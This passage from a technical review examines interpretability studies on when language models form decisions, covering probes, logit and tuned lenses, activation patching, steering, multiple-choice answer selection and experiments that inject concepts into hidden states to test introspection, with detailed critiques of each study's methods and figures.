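A separate experiment suggests that the decision starts to form before the probe can detect it. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of the decisions changed, compared with 40.3% when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. The first half must therefore contribute something to the decision, even though the probe at the halfway point did no better than the text baseline.

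How late the decision appears also depends partly on the material. Most of the probes used three-line reconstructions of the conversations. With full conversations, probes could partly predict the decision before the reasoning, beyond what the text explained, though still much less well than afterwards.

These results do not show whether the decision or the kind of gap becomes readable at an earlier layer, because the two onsets cannot be compared at any single token. At the token that ends the reasoning, the decision's readability peaks by about layer 16 to 20, but the kind of gap is barely readable. Before the reasoning, the kind of gap is readable, but the decision is close to noise at every layer.

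The comparison would work better with the version of the model that Mendi and Bent fine-tuned to answer directly, because that version decides at the prompt. They report its results for the decision probe but not for the probe for the kind of gap.

### Whether to call a tool, and which one

Esakkiraja and colleagues found that a model's decisions about tool calls can be read from its hidden states before it does any reasoning, the opposite of Mendi and Bent's result. They labeled each example by what the model went on to do, so the label doesn't merely describe the request. But the inputs may still explain part of the difference between the two studies.

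One of the two datasets Esakkiraja and colleagues used combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark. In one part the available tools don't fit the request, and in the other they clearly do. A probe could tell the parts apart by whether the tools match the request, before the model has decided anything. Mixing sources in this way inflated the early scores in Mendi and Bent's data. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested on held-out examples, but they didn't include a classifier trained on the text alone.

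Their probes provide some evidence about whether an early decision persists over the course of the text. The decision became harder to read from the hidden states about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then readability recovered. The probe's predictions before and at the end of the reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases. An early leaning towards or away from a call therefore usually lasts, but there are too many exceptions to support a strict claim that the model never reverses it. These figures also do not show whether later layers reverse earlier ones within a single pass.

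To find out whether the early signal has any effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered along the average difference between "tool" and "no tool" states from just before the reasoning. Their abstract gives a range of 7 to 79% for the share of decisions that flipped. At the strongest setting, with 100 held-out examples in each cell, the shares were:

| Model and mode | When2Call, calls suppressed | When2Call, calls induced | BFCL, calls suppressed | BFCL, calls induced |
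|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions, so the effect isn't just due to disturbing the model. In Qwen3-4B, steering flipped more decisions when the model reasoned first. Part of the effect may pass through the written reasoning, or the vector may simply have had more tokens to act on, since the researchers applied it to the prompt and to every token the model wrote. The flip rates without reasoning, which are modest, are the better guide to the early signal's direct influence.

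The study's probes have two labels, "tool" and "no tool", and its flip rates are based on whether a call occurred. Neither measures which tool the model chooses, so the study can't show that the model decides to call a tool before it decides which one.

When2Call, the other dataset, distinguishes three ways of not calling a tool: answering directly, asking for missing information, and explaining that the available tools can't help. Esakkiraja and colleagues merged the three into "no tool". If they had also sorted the model's responses into these categories, they could have tested whether the decision not to call a tool forms before the choice of reply.

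Cheng and colleagues gave the models only one tool at a time, so they don't measure the choice of tool either. The tool was a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The only detail left to specify was the tool's input, such as the expression to calculate, and the probes didn't cover it.

One study compared whether a model needs a tool with whether it calls the tool. In the study's account, the model first assesses internally whether it needs the tool, then acts on that assessment. This account also has two stages, but it differs from commit-then-specify because a call is not a more detailed version of a need.

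The probes give little sign of such a sequence. Cheng and colleagues scored them on held-out questions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In Llama-3.1-70B, they tested every layer at the last five tokens of the question. The call probe scored at least 0.4 at 98.75% of these layer-token positions for arithmetic and 90.25% for TruthfulQA, compared with 86.25% and 39.5% for the need probe. The call is therefore readable at almost every position, rather than only after the need.

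How well a classifier can read the hidden states may again depend on the question's wording. Cheng and colleagues point out that a long arithmetic expression looks difficult, whereas it is hard to tell from a factual question whether a model knows the answer.

Their argument that the two stages come apart relies on the nearly perpendicular directions of the two probes. In the 70B model, the cosine between them at the last token and last layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA. But perpendicular probes can still give correlated readings. If w_n and w_c are the weight vectors for need and call, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, then

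covariance of the two readings = w_nᵀ Σ w_c

This can be large even when w_nᵀw_c = 0, because the numbers in a hidden state tend to vary together. An assessment of need in the middle layers could also influence the call through later computation without leaving a shared direction at the end.

The direct test of whether calls depend on need would be to steer along the need direction and see whether the calls change. Cheng and colleagues steered only along the call direction, arguing that a model's assessment of need has no observable output. But the test only requires observing the calls. After they tried several steering strengths, steering along the call direction corrected between 66.2% and 100% of the mistaken choices in the two models they tested. This confirms that the call direction affects calls, but doesn't establish that calls depend on need.

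In a further test, the need probe controlled the model, forcing a call when it predicted a need and blocking one otherwise. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, this cut the share of mismatches between need and action from 41.6% to 9.4%. The hidden states evidently contain useful information about need, but this doesn't establish that the model uses that information, or that it reaches a decision and then fails to carry it out.

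Models followed their assessments more closely when they had to write them down. Before each problem, Cheng and colleagues had the model answer "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool. Qwen3-8B then acted against its answer on only 2.1% of arithmetic problems, but Qwen3-4B did so on 36.4% of TruthfulQA questions. Asking the question also changed whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 49.3% of arithmetic problems. Because the prompt made the models answer first, the experiment doesn't show the order in which a model decides and works when it is given only the problem.

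### A broad category that appears after a narrow one

In some image models, the broad label appears later than the narrow one. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) examines LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, which both convert image patches into tokens and pass them through the layers of a language model.

The researchers took 2,392 objects from photographs and replaced everything around each object with grey. In separate prompts, they asked which of eight scenes the object came from and whether that scene was indoors or outdoors. The labels are nested, since a kitchen is always indoors and a coast is always outdoors.

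Vilas and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the image tokens at each layer, as the logit lens does, rather than training a probe. For each layer, they averaged the correct label's logit over the three patches where it was highest, then calculated an AUC for how well this average separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

In InternVL, the AUC for the scene was already 0.63 at the first layer and peaked at about 0.79. The AUC for indoors versus outdoors started near 0.5 and rose to 0.85 around layers 25 to 28. In LLaVA, the AUC for the scene rose from 0.67 to about 0.81, while the AUC for the broad category stayed below 0.5 until the last few layers.

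The late rise in InternVL shows only when the image tokens begin to resemble the word "indoor", because the measure captures only that resemblance. If the tokens already favour "kitchen" at an earlier layer, one could recover the broad category at that layer by adding up the scores for the four indoor scenes, as the nested-label argument requires.

It is also hard to tell from this result when the model decides. If the image comes before the question, as is common in such models, the image tokens can't receive information from the question. Their hidden states would be the same whether the prompt asks what the scene is or only whether it is indoors or outdoors, so any choice between the answers would have to happen at later tokens.

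Some of the behavioural results bear more closely on whether the scene answer depends on the indoor-or-outdoor answer. Vilas and colleagues found that the best predictor of a correct indoor-or-outdoor answer was the object's size, while the best predictor of a correct scene answer was how exclusively the object belongs to one kind of scene. In InternVL, more exclusive objects made the indoor-or-outdoor answer slightly less reliable, after allowing for size and frequency. If the models picked a scene by first settling on indoors or outdoors, we might instead expect the same objects to make both questions easy.

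These patterns suggest that the two answers rely on partly different cues, which is weak evidence against the idea that the models compute the scene from the broad category. They don't rule it out, because the models answered the two questions in separate runs. A model could still compute "indoor" as a step toward "kitchen", using different cues than it uses when asked directly whether a scene is indoors or outdoors.

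## Evidence from reading hidden states as words

A lens turns each layer's hidden state into a ranking of possible next tokens. Researchers usually take the token the model finally writes and plot its rank at each layer. If the model always writes its top-scoring token, this curve ends at rank 1. The onset threshold is then a rank, such as tenth or first.

A rank curve avoids one weakness of the probe studies because it tracks the model's output rather than a label attached to the prompt. But a lens only measures how closely a hidden state resembles the output form of a word. Suppose a network separates good reviews from bad ones at layer 15, along a direction unrelated to the words "positive" and "negative", and a block at layer 30 converts that direction into a word. The rank curve would place the onset of the choice at layer 30, 15 layers too late.

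### Early guesses that later layers replace

Gupta and colleagues gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and used the tuned lens to read the top next-word guess at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the first layer's guesses but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of the common-word guesses. When the first layer's guess was a rare token, outside the thousand most common, the final layer almost always predicted a different token.

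They call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their explanation, the early layers have not yet gathered enough context, so the best guess is a word that is common in text generally. Later layers find a word that fits the context.

The figures suggest that later layers replace early guesses rather than add detail to them, although the word "refine" makes the process sound like commit-then-specify. If 75% of guesses start among the ten most common tokens and only 34% of predictions end there, at least 41 of every 75 guesses that start in that group must leave it. More than half of the guesses that start there therefore don't keep even the coarse property of being a very common word.

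It is also unclear whether these guesses come from the network or the lens. The tuned lens is trained to match the final layer's predictions. When a hidden state contains little information about the context, the lens can do no better than predict words by their overall frequency, so it would favour "the" even if the network did not. A lens that always guessed the same common token would be wrong at least two times in three, since the ten most common tokens make up only a third of the final predictions. An 80% overturn rate is therefore weak evidence that the network made an early prediction and then changed it.

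In the logit lens, by contrast, rare tokens dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states, and they ran two checks on the tuned lens. First, they found that it gave common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does. Second, they retrained it with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early guess. These checks make it unlikely that common tokens simply dominated the lens's training, but the lens could still be falling back on word frequencies because the early states offer little else.

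### Allowed answers first, verdict last

Gupta and colleagues also tested tasks with a fixed set of answers. In one, the model answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark with A, B, C or D, and in another it labelled the sentiment of a short text "positive" or "negative". Each prompt began with four worked examples.

The valid options rose from low ranks in the vocabulary to the top ranks, usually within the first half of the network, and the choice among them came later. On exam questions, Pythia's top option kept switching but tended to be A in the middle layers. On sentiment, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

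This fits poorly with a commit-then-specify account, in which the binary choice should come early. Here the set of allowed answers comes early and the binary verdict comes last. Calling "some option letter" the coarse label and "C" the fine one would restore the expected order, but only because "C" is itself an option letter, so the coarse label could never come later. The worked examples also fix the answer format, so the model has little to decide about it.

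The verdict may still form earlier than the rank curve suggests, because a default can hide it. Let d be the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" at some layer, and split it into two parts:

d = b + s

Here b is a lean towards "positive" shared by every text, and s is the individual text's contribution. Suppose b is 2, and s is +1.5 for favourable texts and −1.5 for unfavourable ones. Then d is 3.5 or 0.5, and the lens ranks "positive" first in both cases. A probe with its own cut-off at 2 would separate the two kinds perfectly. The lens shows "negative" only once s falls below −2, so it identifies the point at which the text's contribution outweighs the shared lean. Averaging over many texts also hides any that settled earlier.

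For favourable texts, the same default makes the onset look too early. "Positive" already ranks first in the middle layers, so a first-crossing rule would put the decision there, even though "positive" also ranks first in those layers for unfavourable texts.

Ordinary text may have this problem too. When the final word is a determiner such as "the", it first reaches the top rank at about layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easy words need less computation. But early layers default to common words, so a common word will reach the top rank early whenever the default happens to be right. They found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time the word rose to the top rank instead of the first. This removes readings that later layers reverse, but not defaults that stay in place.

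### Moving a sentiment state into an exam question

Gupta and colleagues tested the two phases by activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They copied the hidden state at the answer position from a run on a sentiment prompt into the same layer and position in a run on an exam question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters when they patched early layers, but answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones.

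They used the tuned lens to predict where the switch would happen. They defined the transition layer as the first at which the top-ranked tokens were exactly the allowed options (the top four tokens for exam questions and the top two for sentiment). The prediction matched the patching results in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, the predicted transition was too late, because "neutral", which was not an allowed answer, ranked among the top two tokens for sentiment, and only three of the four letters reached the top four for exam questions.

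The output had to switch from letters to sentiment answers at some layer, because patching after the last layer copies the sentiment answer outright, while patching near the start changes little if both prompts end with similar tokens. The location of the switch is more informative. By the later layers, the state at the answer position determines which set of answers the model will use, and the remaining layers don't restore the letters, even though their attention blocks can still attend to the exam question.

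The test doesn't show at which layer the verdict forms, because the scoring treats "positive" and "negative" alike. A small addition, checking whether the output matches the sentiment of the original text, would have shown this. After the patch, the only text available to the remaining layers is the exam question and its examples, so they can't work out that sentiment themselves. If the output matched it more often than chance, the patched state must already have contained the verdict. If such matches began at the transition layer, the verdict would have formed along with the answer set, and its late appearance in the rank curves would be an effect of the default.

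A third experiment, on factual answers of up to three tokens, looks more like commitment followed by detail. With an answer such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. But the later tokens may need fewer layers because the text already makes them easy to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

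The comparison with shorter answers may even count against commit-then-specify accounts. In the same model, one-token answers reached the top rank at about layer 15, ten layers earlier than the first token of longer answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have to anticipate the later tokens before it can start. If so, some of the detail would form before the model writes the first token. But the gap between short and long answers disappeared when the model gave a wrong answer, and names that take several tokens may be harder to recall.

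### The steepest step in a curve

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal make the stronger claim that a model commits to its answer at a single layer. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers used the logit lens to rank the four option letters only against each other, so their results can't show the phase in which the options rise in rank relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

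The printed formula for this "hard decision layer", where the final answer's average rank improves most, is

hard decision layer = arg max over l of (average rank at layer l − average rank at layer l−1)

Rank 1 is the best, so an improvement makes this difference negative. As printed, the formula selects the layer where the answer's rank worsens most. The reported ranks improve at the chosen layers, so only the printed sign seems to be wrong.

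A more serious problem is that the definition returns a layer for any network, whether or not the network makes a discrete commitment, because every curve has a steepest step. With four options, an answer that the lens can't yet identify has an average rank of about 2.5, and the final answer has rank 1 at the last layer by definition, so the curve has to fall by about 1.5. If it fell almost evenly over the 36 layers of the Qwen model, each step would be about 0.04, and small irregularities would still make one of them the steepest.

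The size of the step is better evidence. The table below gives the average rank just before and at the chosen layer, for an easier and a harder dataset. The share, calculated from the published ranks, is the fraction of the remaining distance to rank 1 that the curve covers in that layer.

| Model | Chosen layer | CommonsenseQA rank | Share | SuperGPQA rank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 99% | 2.22 → 1.05 | 96% |
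| Llama, 8B | 18 of 32 (23 on SuperGPQA) | 2.54 → 1.52 | 66% | 2.11 → 1.58 | 48% |
| Mistral, 7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 63% | 2.08 → 1.50 | 54% |
| Granite, 2B | 32 of 40 (33 on SuperGPQA) | 2.45 → 1.73 | 50% | 2.12 → 1.74 | 34% |

Qwen's average rank of 1.01 means that the final answer already ranks first for nearly every question, so the jump happens at the same layer throughout the dataset. The other three models cover between a third and two thirds of the distance in their steepest step. This could reflect gradual change, or sharp jumps at different layers for different questions, which an average would smooth out.

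In Llama, later layers also change many answers after the supposed decision. The lens reading's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rises from 0.63 after the step to 0.80 at the final layer, so the top option must change on at least 17 of the 100 questions. On SuperGPQA, it falls from 0.41 to 0.32. The decision seems to persist well in Qwen but only weakly in Llama.

The chosen layer stayed at 25 in Qwen and 18 in Llama with three, four or five options. Fine-tuning on each dataset didn't change it either, except in Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from layer 23 to 18. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal take this stability as a sign that the layer is an intrinsic property of the architecture.

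But layer 25 could instead be where Qwen's hidden states become readable with the logit lens. The lens's accuracy is close to chance before that layer, which would also happen if the choice were already present in a form the lens can't decode. When Qwen wrote solutions to maths problems, the top next token also settled at around layer 25, although this task has no set of options.

The reading's accuracy also varies with the option labels. In Qwen, it is 0.70 after the step and 0.72 at the end with letters, but 0.57 and 0.77 with roman numerals. The questions and options are the same, so the step seems to depend partly on how the model expresses its choice as a label. The researchers acknowledge that middle layers may favour other forms of an answer, such as "b" or "second", which they didn't count.

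### Rank and probability can give different dates

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on models that write out their reasoning. At the end of each reasoning step, they read the probability of the correct answer's token at every second layer. The probability was close to chance in the early layers, rose through the middle of the network and often climbed sharply near the end. In 12 of 14 test configurations with Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the increase came in the last 13% of layers.

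In the same Llama model, the steepest drop in rank came at layer 18 of 32 on most datasets, whereas the last 13% is only about the last four layers. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, but the choice of measure alone could produce such a gap. Suppose that at layer 18 the letter B has a logit of 3, the other three letters each have 1, and a thousand unrelated tokens each have 5. B ranks first among the options, but its probability is only about 0.01%. If the later layers only lower the unrelated tokens' logits to −5, B's probability rises to 57%, although the logits of the four options haven't changed. A late rise in probability can therefore mean that the network is suppressing unrelated tokens after it has made its choice.

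The late rise doesn't appear everywhere. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the correct answer's probability at the final layer was 65,600 times its value at the first layer on a set of maths problems, but lower than at the first layer on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Such ratios depend heavily on how small the first value is. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that settles firmly on a wrong one would show no rise. Li and colleagues do not claim that answers generally form late.

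They also removed the answer token's direction from the hidden state at four depths. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on a planning task, with the largest effect in the late layers. The late readings are therefore not just an artefact of the lens. But the test had only 20 questions, and the researchers reported the strongest of four settings. Removing the direction early might have less effect because later layers can write it back.

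### One choice with several onsets

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, timed a single choice with three measures. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers, a question and two documents that supported different answers. For example, one document dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict. On 30 items, the median onset of the choice between documents was

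- layer 4.5 for the logit lens, which compared the first token of one answer with the first token of the other
- layer 11 for a score based on a small set of feed-forward neurons that predict the choice
- layer 15 for a measure based on attention alone.

Assefa and Cho infer that the neurons carry a commitment that forms after the first preference between the two answers. However, the lens result may place that preference too early. The eventual answer can score higher than the alternative while both tokens are still thousands of places down the ranking, and one year may score higher than another only because it is more common in text.

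The choice was easiest to read from a direction in the hidden state at layer 13, averaged over the answer tokens. This direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.994 on held-out questions. Readings from before the answer were much weaker, and the hidden state at the answer tokens may partly reflect what the model is already writing. Steering suggests that the direction also influences the choice. Adding it raised the share of answers that followed the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. Steering with random directions left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%.

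The same study examined whether the model would mention the conflict and which document it would follow, which roughly correspond to a coarse and a fine choice. Whether it would mention the conflict was most readable at layer 17, just before the response began, with an AUROC of 0.767. Which document it would follow was most readable at layer 13, during the answer. The coarse choice was therefore most readable earlier in the text but at a deeper layer. Neither order is reliable evidence that the model decides in stages, because the layer where a choice is most readable doesn't show where the choice first appears, and the two layers were measured at different tokens.

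In *Hidden Commitment*, the vocabulary reading has the earliest onset, but in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that it came last. They studied emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, sound and images. Steering the model's writing towards an emotion worked best at layer 19, and a probe for the emotion reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20. Across 90 runs, the emotion's name entered the logit lens's top 50 at a median of layer 23. Its typical rank rose from around 10,000 at layer 22 to the top two at layer 23.

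This is a good example of information that can be read, and used by later layers, before it appears as a word. But the three figures don't measure one event within a single run. The probe classified the emotion in a fixed set of input samples, the lens followed a word in separate prompted runs, and the steering score came from running an emotion classifier on the generated text.

The layer identified by the probe also depends on the threshold. The probe's accuracy reached 95% of its peak at layer 20 but kept rising slowly until layer 27. The best layer for steering was 18 or 20, depending on the steering strength. In another model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, the order reversed, with the probe most accurate at layer 10 and steering most effective at layer 19.

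Steering Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, had no more effect than adding a random direction. Wang and colleagues argue that by then the model has committed to a word. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layer could turn a general direction for joy into suitable words.

In the tool example, a lens can track the choice to call a tool, but tracking the choice of tool needs a probe. Because of these differences, a network that settled both choices at the same layer could appear to make them in either order. It would appear to choose the tool first if the lens reading lagged behind the probe by three layers, as it did for emotion, and to commit to a call and then specify it if the lens reading came early, as it did for the conflicting documents.

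## Evidence from tests that separate the choice from its content

Some studies avoid part of the nested-label problem by varying a choice and its content independently, or by asking the model about each separately.

### Picking an option, then finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must work out which option is right and which letter labels it. The option and the letter each have four possible values, so neither has the early advantage that nesting gives. Wong and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour-copying prompts. The colour-copying prompts need no outside knowledge, since each states an object's colour and then asks for it.

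Every prompt ended with "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket, so the model's next token had to be a letter. The researchers trained four-way probes on ARC-Easy at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of this ending. The training prompts always listed A first and D last, so a probe that learned to predict "A" could be detecting either the letter or the first position in the list.

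To find out which, they shuffled the letters in the test prompts, keeping the options in the same order, and did not retrain the probes. Suppose the options now read (C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown, and white is correct. A probe that tracks position in the list still predicts "A", while a probe that tracks letters predicts "C".

After the last option, the probes were highly accurate in the middle layers when the researchers scored them by place, but their accuracy collapsed at every layer when the researchers scored them by letter. Near the end of the prompt, accuracy for the letter rose almost to its maximum in the late layers, and accuracy for the place collapsed. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models choose an option as soon as they have read them all, and look up its letter only when they are about to write it.

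The evidence that the network picks a winner early is stronger than the evidence that it determines the letter late. The letter and the position always matched in the training data, so each probe could have learned whichever was easier to read and ignored the other. The hidden state after the last option might already contain the letter, alongside a stronger signal for the position. Probes trained on shuffled prompts could settle this. The two readings also come from different tokens, so they show an order across the text, not across layers.

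It is also unclear whether the probes detect a choice, because the paper describes their target both as the correct option and as the option the model selects. The two will mostly be the same on easy questions.

### Moving the mark of a correct option

Wong and colleagues trained a second kind of probe at the line break after each option to detect whether that option was correct. Trained only on ARC-Easy, the probe perfectly separated right from wrong colours in the copying task, from layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen.

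They then tested whether the models use this signal. They built pairs of prompts with different correct letters by swapping either two letters or two contents, and copied hidden states from one prompt to the other. In one version they copied only the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction, and in another the whole state. They measured the effect on the logit of the letter that is correct in the source prompt:

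faithfulness = (patched − unpatched)/(source − unpatched)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the logit reached its value in the source run. The researchers paired each option in the source prompt with an option in the other prompt, either by content or by letter.

| Swapped between prompts | Options matched by | Llama, probe direction | Llama, whole state | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, whole state |
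|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Contents | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Contents | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The probe direction has an effect only when the options are matched by letter. Wong and colleagues suggest that this part of the state is tied to the letter and may help the model route the winning option to it. A simpler explanation is that the direction marks an option as correct. Matching by content copies the mark from "white" to "white", which already has it, so nothing should change. Matching by letter puts the mark on a wrong option, and the model then shifts towards that option's letter. If this explanation is right, the result is good evidence for a form of dependence, because moving the mark shifts the model's choice of letter.

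The whole-state results suggest that the state at the end of each option contains that option's letter, where later layers can look it up. When only the letters differ and the options are matched by content, the copied state belongs to the same correct option with a different letter in front of it, and copying it still transfers most or all of the effect.

The four-way signal after the last option did not pass the same kind of test. Copying it had almost no effect, whereas copying the corresponding signal at the opening bracket had a very large one. Swapping the letters leaves the winner's place in the list unchanged, so a null result is unsurprising in that case. But the effect was also close to zero when the contents were swapped, which does change the winner's place. The model may not use this summary of the winner at all and instead attend from the end of the prompt to the marks on the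 individual options.

Copying a whole state to the option with the same letter but different content had little effect in Llama (0.18) but a large one in Qwen (0.91). Wong and colleagues think Llama's states depend more on the surrounding content. Shuffling the letters considerably rearranged Qwen's hidden states at the letter tokens, while Llama's mostly still followed the order of the list.

These results support the idea that a network selects an answer before naming it, at least in two fairly small models. They don't support the idea that it makes a binary choice first and fills in the details later, because the first step already picks one of four contents. The lens studies, in which the allowed letters rise in rank together before one ranks highest, probably show only the naming step.

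### Noticing an injected concept and naming it

In experiments on introspection, researchers add a concept to a model's hidden states. They then ask whether the model notices anything, a coarse yes-or-no question, and if so, what it notices. Lindsey (2026) introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the hidden state for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word and subtracted the average state for other words. Lindsey then added the vector while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought".

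With the best settings, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one.

In successful answers, the model reports noticing an injection before it names the injected word, but only because Lindsey's scoring required that order. After injections at late layers, the model sometimes named the word before it reported noticing anything. In one answer, it denied detecting anything, used the injected word "amphitheaters" by accident, and then reversed its denial.

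*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures detection of an injected concept separately from naming it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. Their detection rate is the share of trials in which the model reports an injection. To measure naming, they started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and checked whether the model completed it with the right concept. The model can therefore name the concept correctly without having detected the injection.

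Detection was most frequent when the researchers injected the concept in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as the injection moved towards the late layers. These are the layers where the researchers added the concept, not where the network computed its answer, so the pattern doesn't establish that the network notices a concept before identifying it. A vector for "bread" added at layer 55 can push the output directly towards the word "bread". Correct naming in that case shows that the last few layers are enough for naming, but not that naming happens only in those layers when the concept is added at layer 30.

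Interventions after the injection give better evidence about where detection happens. Macar and colleagues added the concept at layer 37, then replaced the output of each later feed-forward block, one at a time, with that block's average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the output at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They traced part of the process to "gate" features, which promote the answer "No" unless other features suppress them. Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to the added concept and together suppress the gates.

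When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their values without an injection, detection (reporting that something was there) fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming mostly survived the loss of detection, which counts against the idea that the detail depends on the coarse decision. But the test isn't clean, because the researchers' opening words had already supplied the "Yes".

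The model also doesn't choose the concept, which is in the hidden state from the moment of injection. Some of the features that suppress the gates are specific to one concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. The decision to report something therefore depends partly on the detail, which is the reverse of a commit-then-specify account. But the design more or less guarantees this, because the researchers supply the detail before the model makes the decision.

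### Detection or a general shift towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting the Disturbance* that a model can appear to detect an injected concept because the injection shifts its answers towards "yes" in general. They injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much the logit of "YES" rose relative to "NO". The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised this difference by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when the question had an obvious negative answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

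The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, with a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same pattern in the same model. So for Llama-3.1-8B, a higher score for "yes" is not evidence of detection.

Lindsey measured written answers rather than these shifts. Without an injection, "NO" led by an average of 3.96 in Llama, so even a shift of 3.19 toward "YES" would leave "NO" ahead by about 0.8. Hahami and colleagues got an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% only because they subtracted the initial lead. Lindsey also tested unrelated questions and found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to them more often, so we can't assume the objection holds for every model.

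Macar and colleagues tested whether a model detects injected concepts only because the injection pushes it along a single "yes" direction. If so, a push the opposite way could not also produce a "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection.

They also split each concept vector into a part along the average difference between often-detected and rarely-detected concepts, and a remainder. Replacing the first part of an often-detected concept with that of a rarely-detected one lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the remainder instead lowered it to 44.4%. A single direction therefore accounts for much but not all of the effect.

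Neither result rules out a less orderly bias, in which any large disturbance makes the model less likely to answer "no", whatever the question. The gates could work this way, since many are associated with negative answers to questions in general. Asking unrelated questions tests this directly, and the results differed between Opus 4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Hahami and colleagues also devised a task that a general shift toward "yes" can't solve. They told Llama that one of ten sentences contained an injected thought and asked which one. For injections at layer 2, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. It could do neither when the injection came in later layers.

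Llama could thus locate a disturbance even though its yes-or-no answers gave no usable sign that it had detected one. In this case, the detail is available without a reliable coarse decision, at least when the prompt already answers the coarse question by stating that there is an injection.

### Whether and where at the same token

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) have the model report in one answer whether a token was altered and, if so, which one. Their prompts contain ten labelled tokens. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of them or change nothing, and the model must answer with the altered token's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use anything it has already written.

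On average across six labelling schemes, three models located 44% to 66% of the injections. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of runs without an injection. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest on both measures.

This design meets two conditions that most of the probe studies don't meet. Both readings come from the last prompt token in the same forward pass, and the fine label doesn't determine the coarse one. The coarse label is whether the model reports any position, and the fine label is the position the researchers altered. For example, the model can still report "none" after an injection at the sixth token.

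In the middle layers, runs with an injection that end in a position begin to separate from those that end in "none". The altered position becomes readable later and more abruptly, at layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 in Gemma-3-12B. All three model families show this order, which a commit-then-specify account predicts.

The comparison is still uneven because Zou and colleagues measured the two onsets differently. They calculated a direction for the coarse label from runs whose outcome they knew, but for the position they used clustering, which sorts hidden states into groups without using the labels. Clustering finds a difference only when it is large compared with the other variation in the states, so a trained probe might have detected the position several layers earlier.

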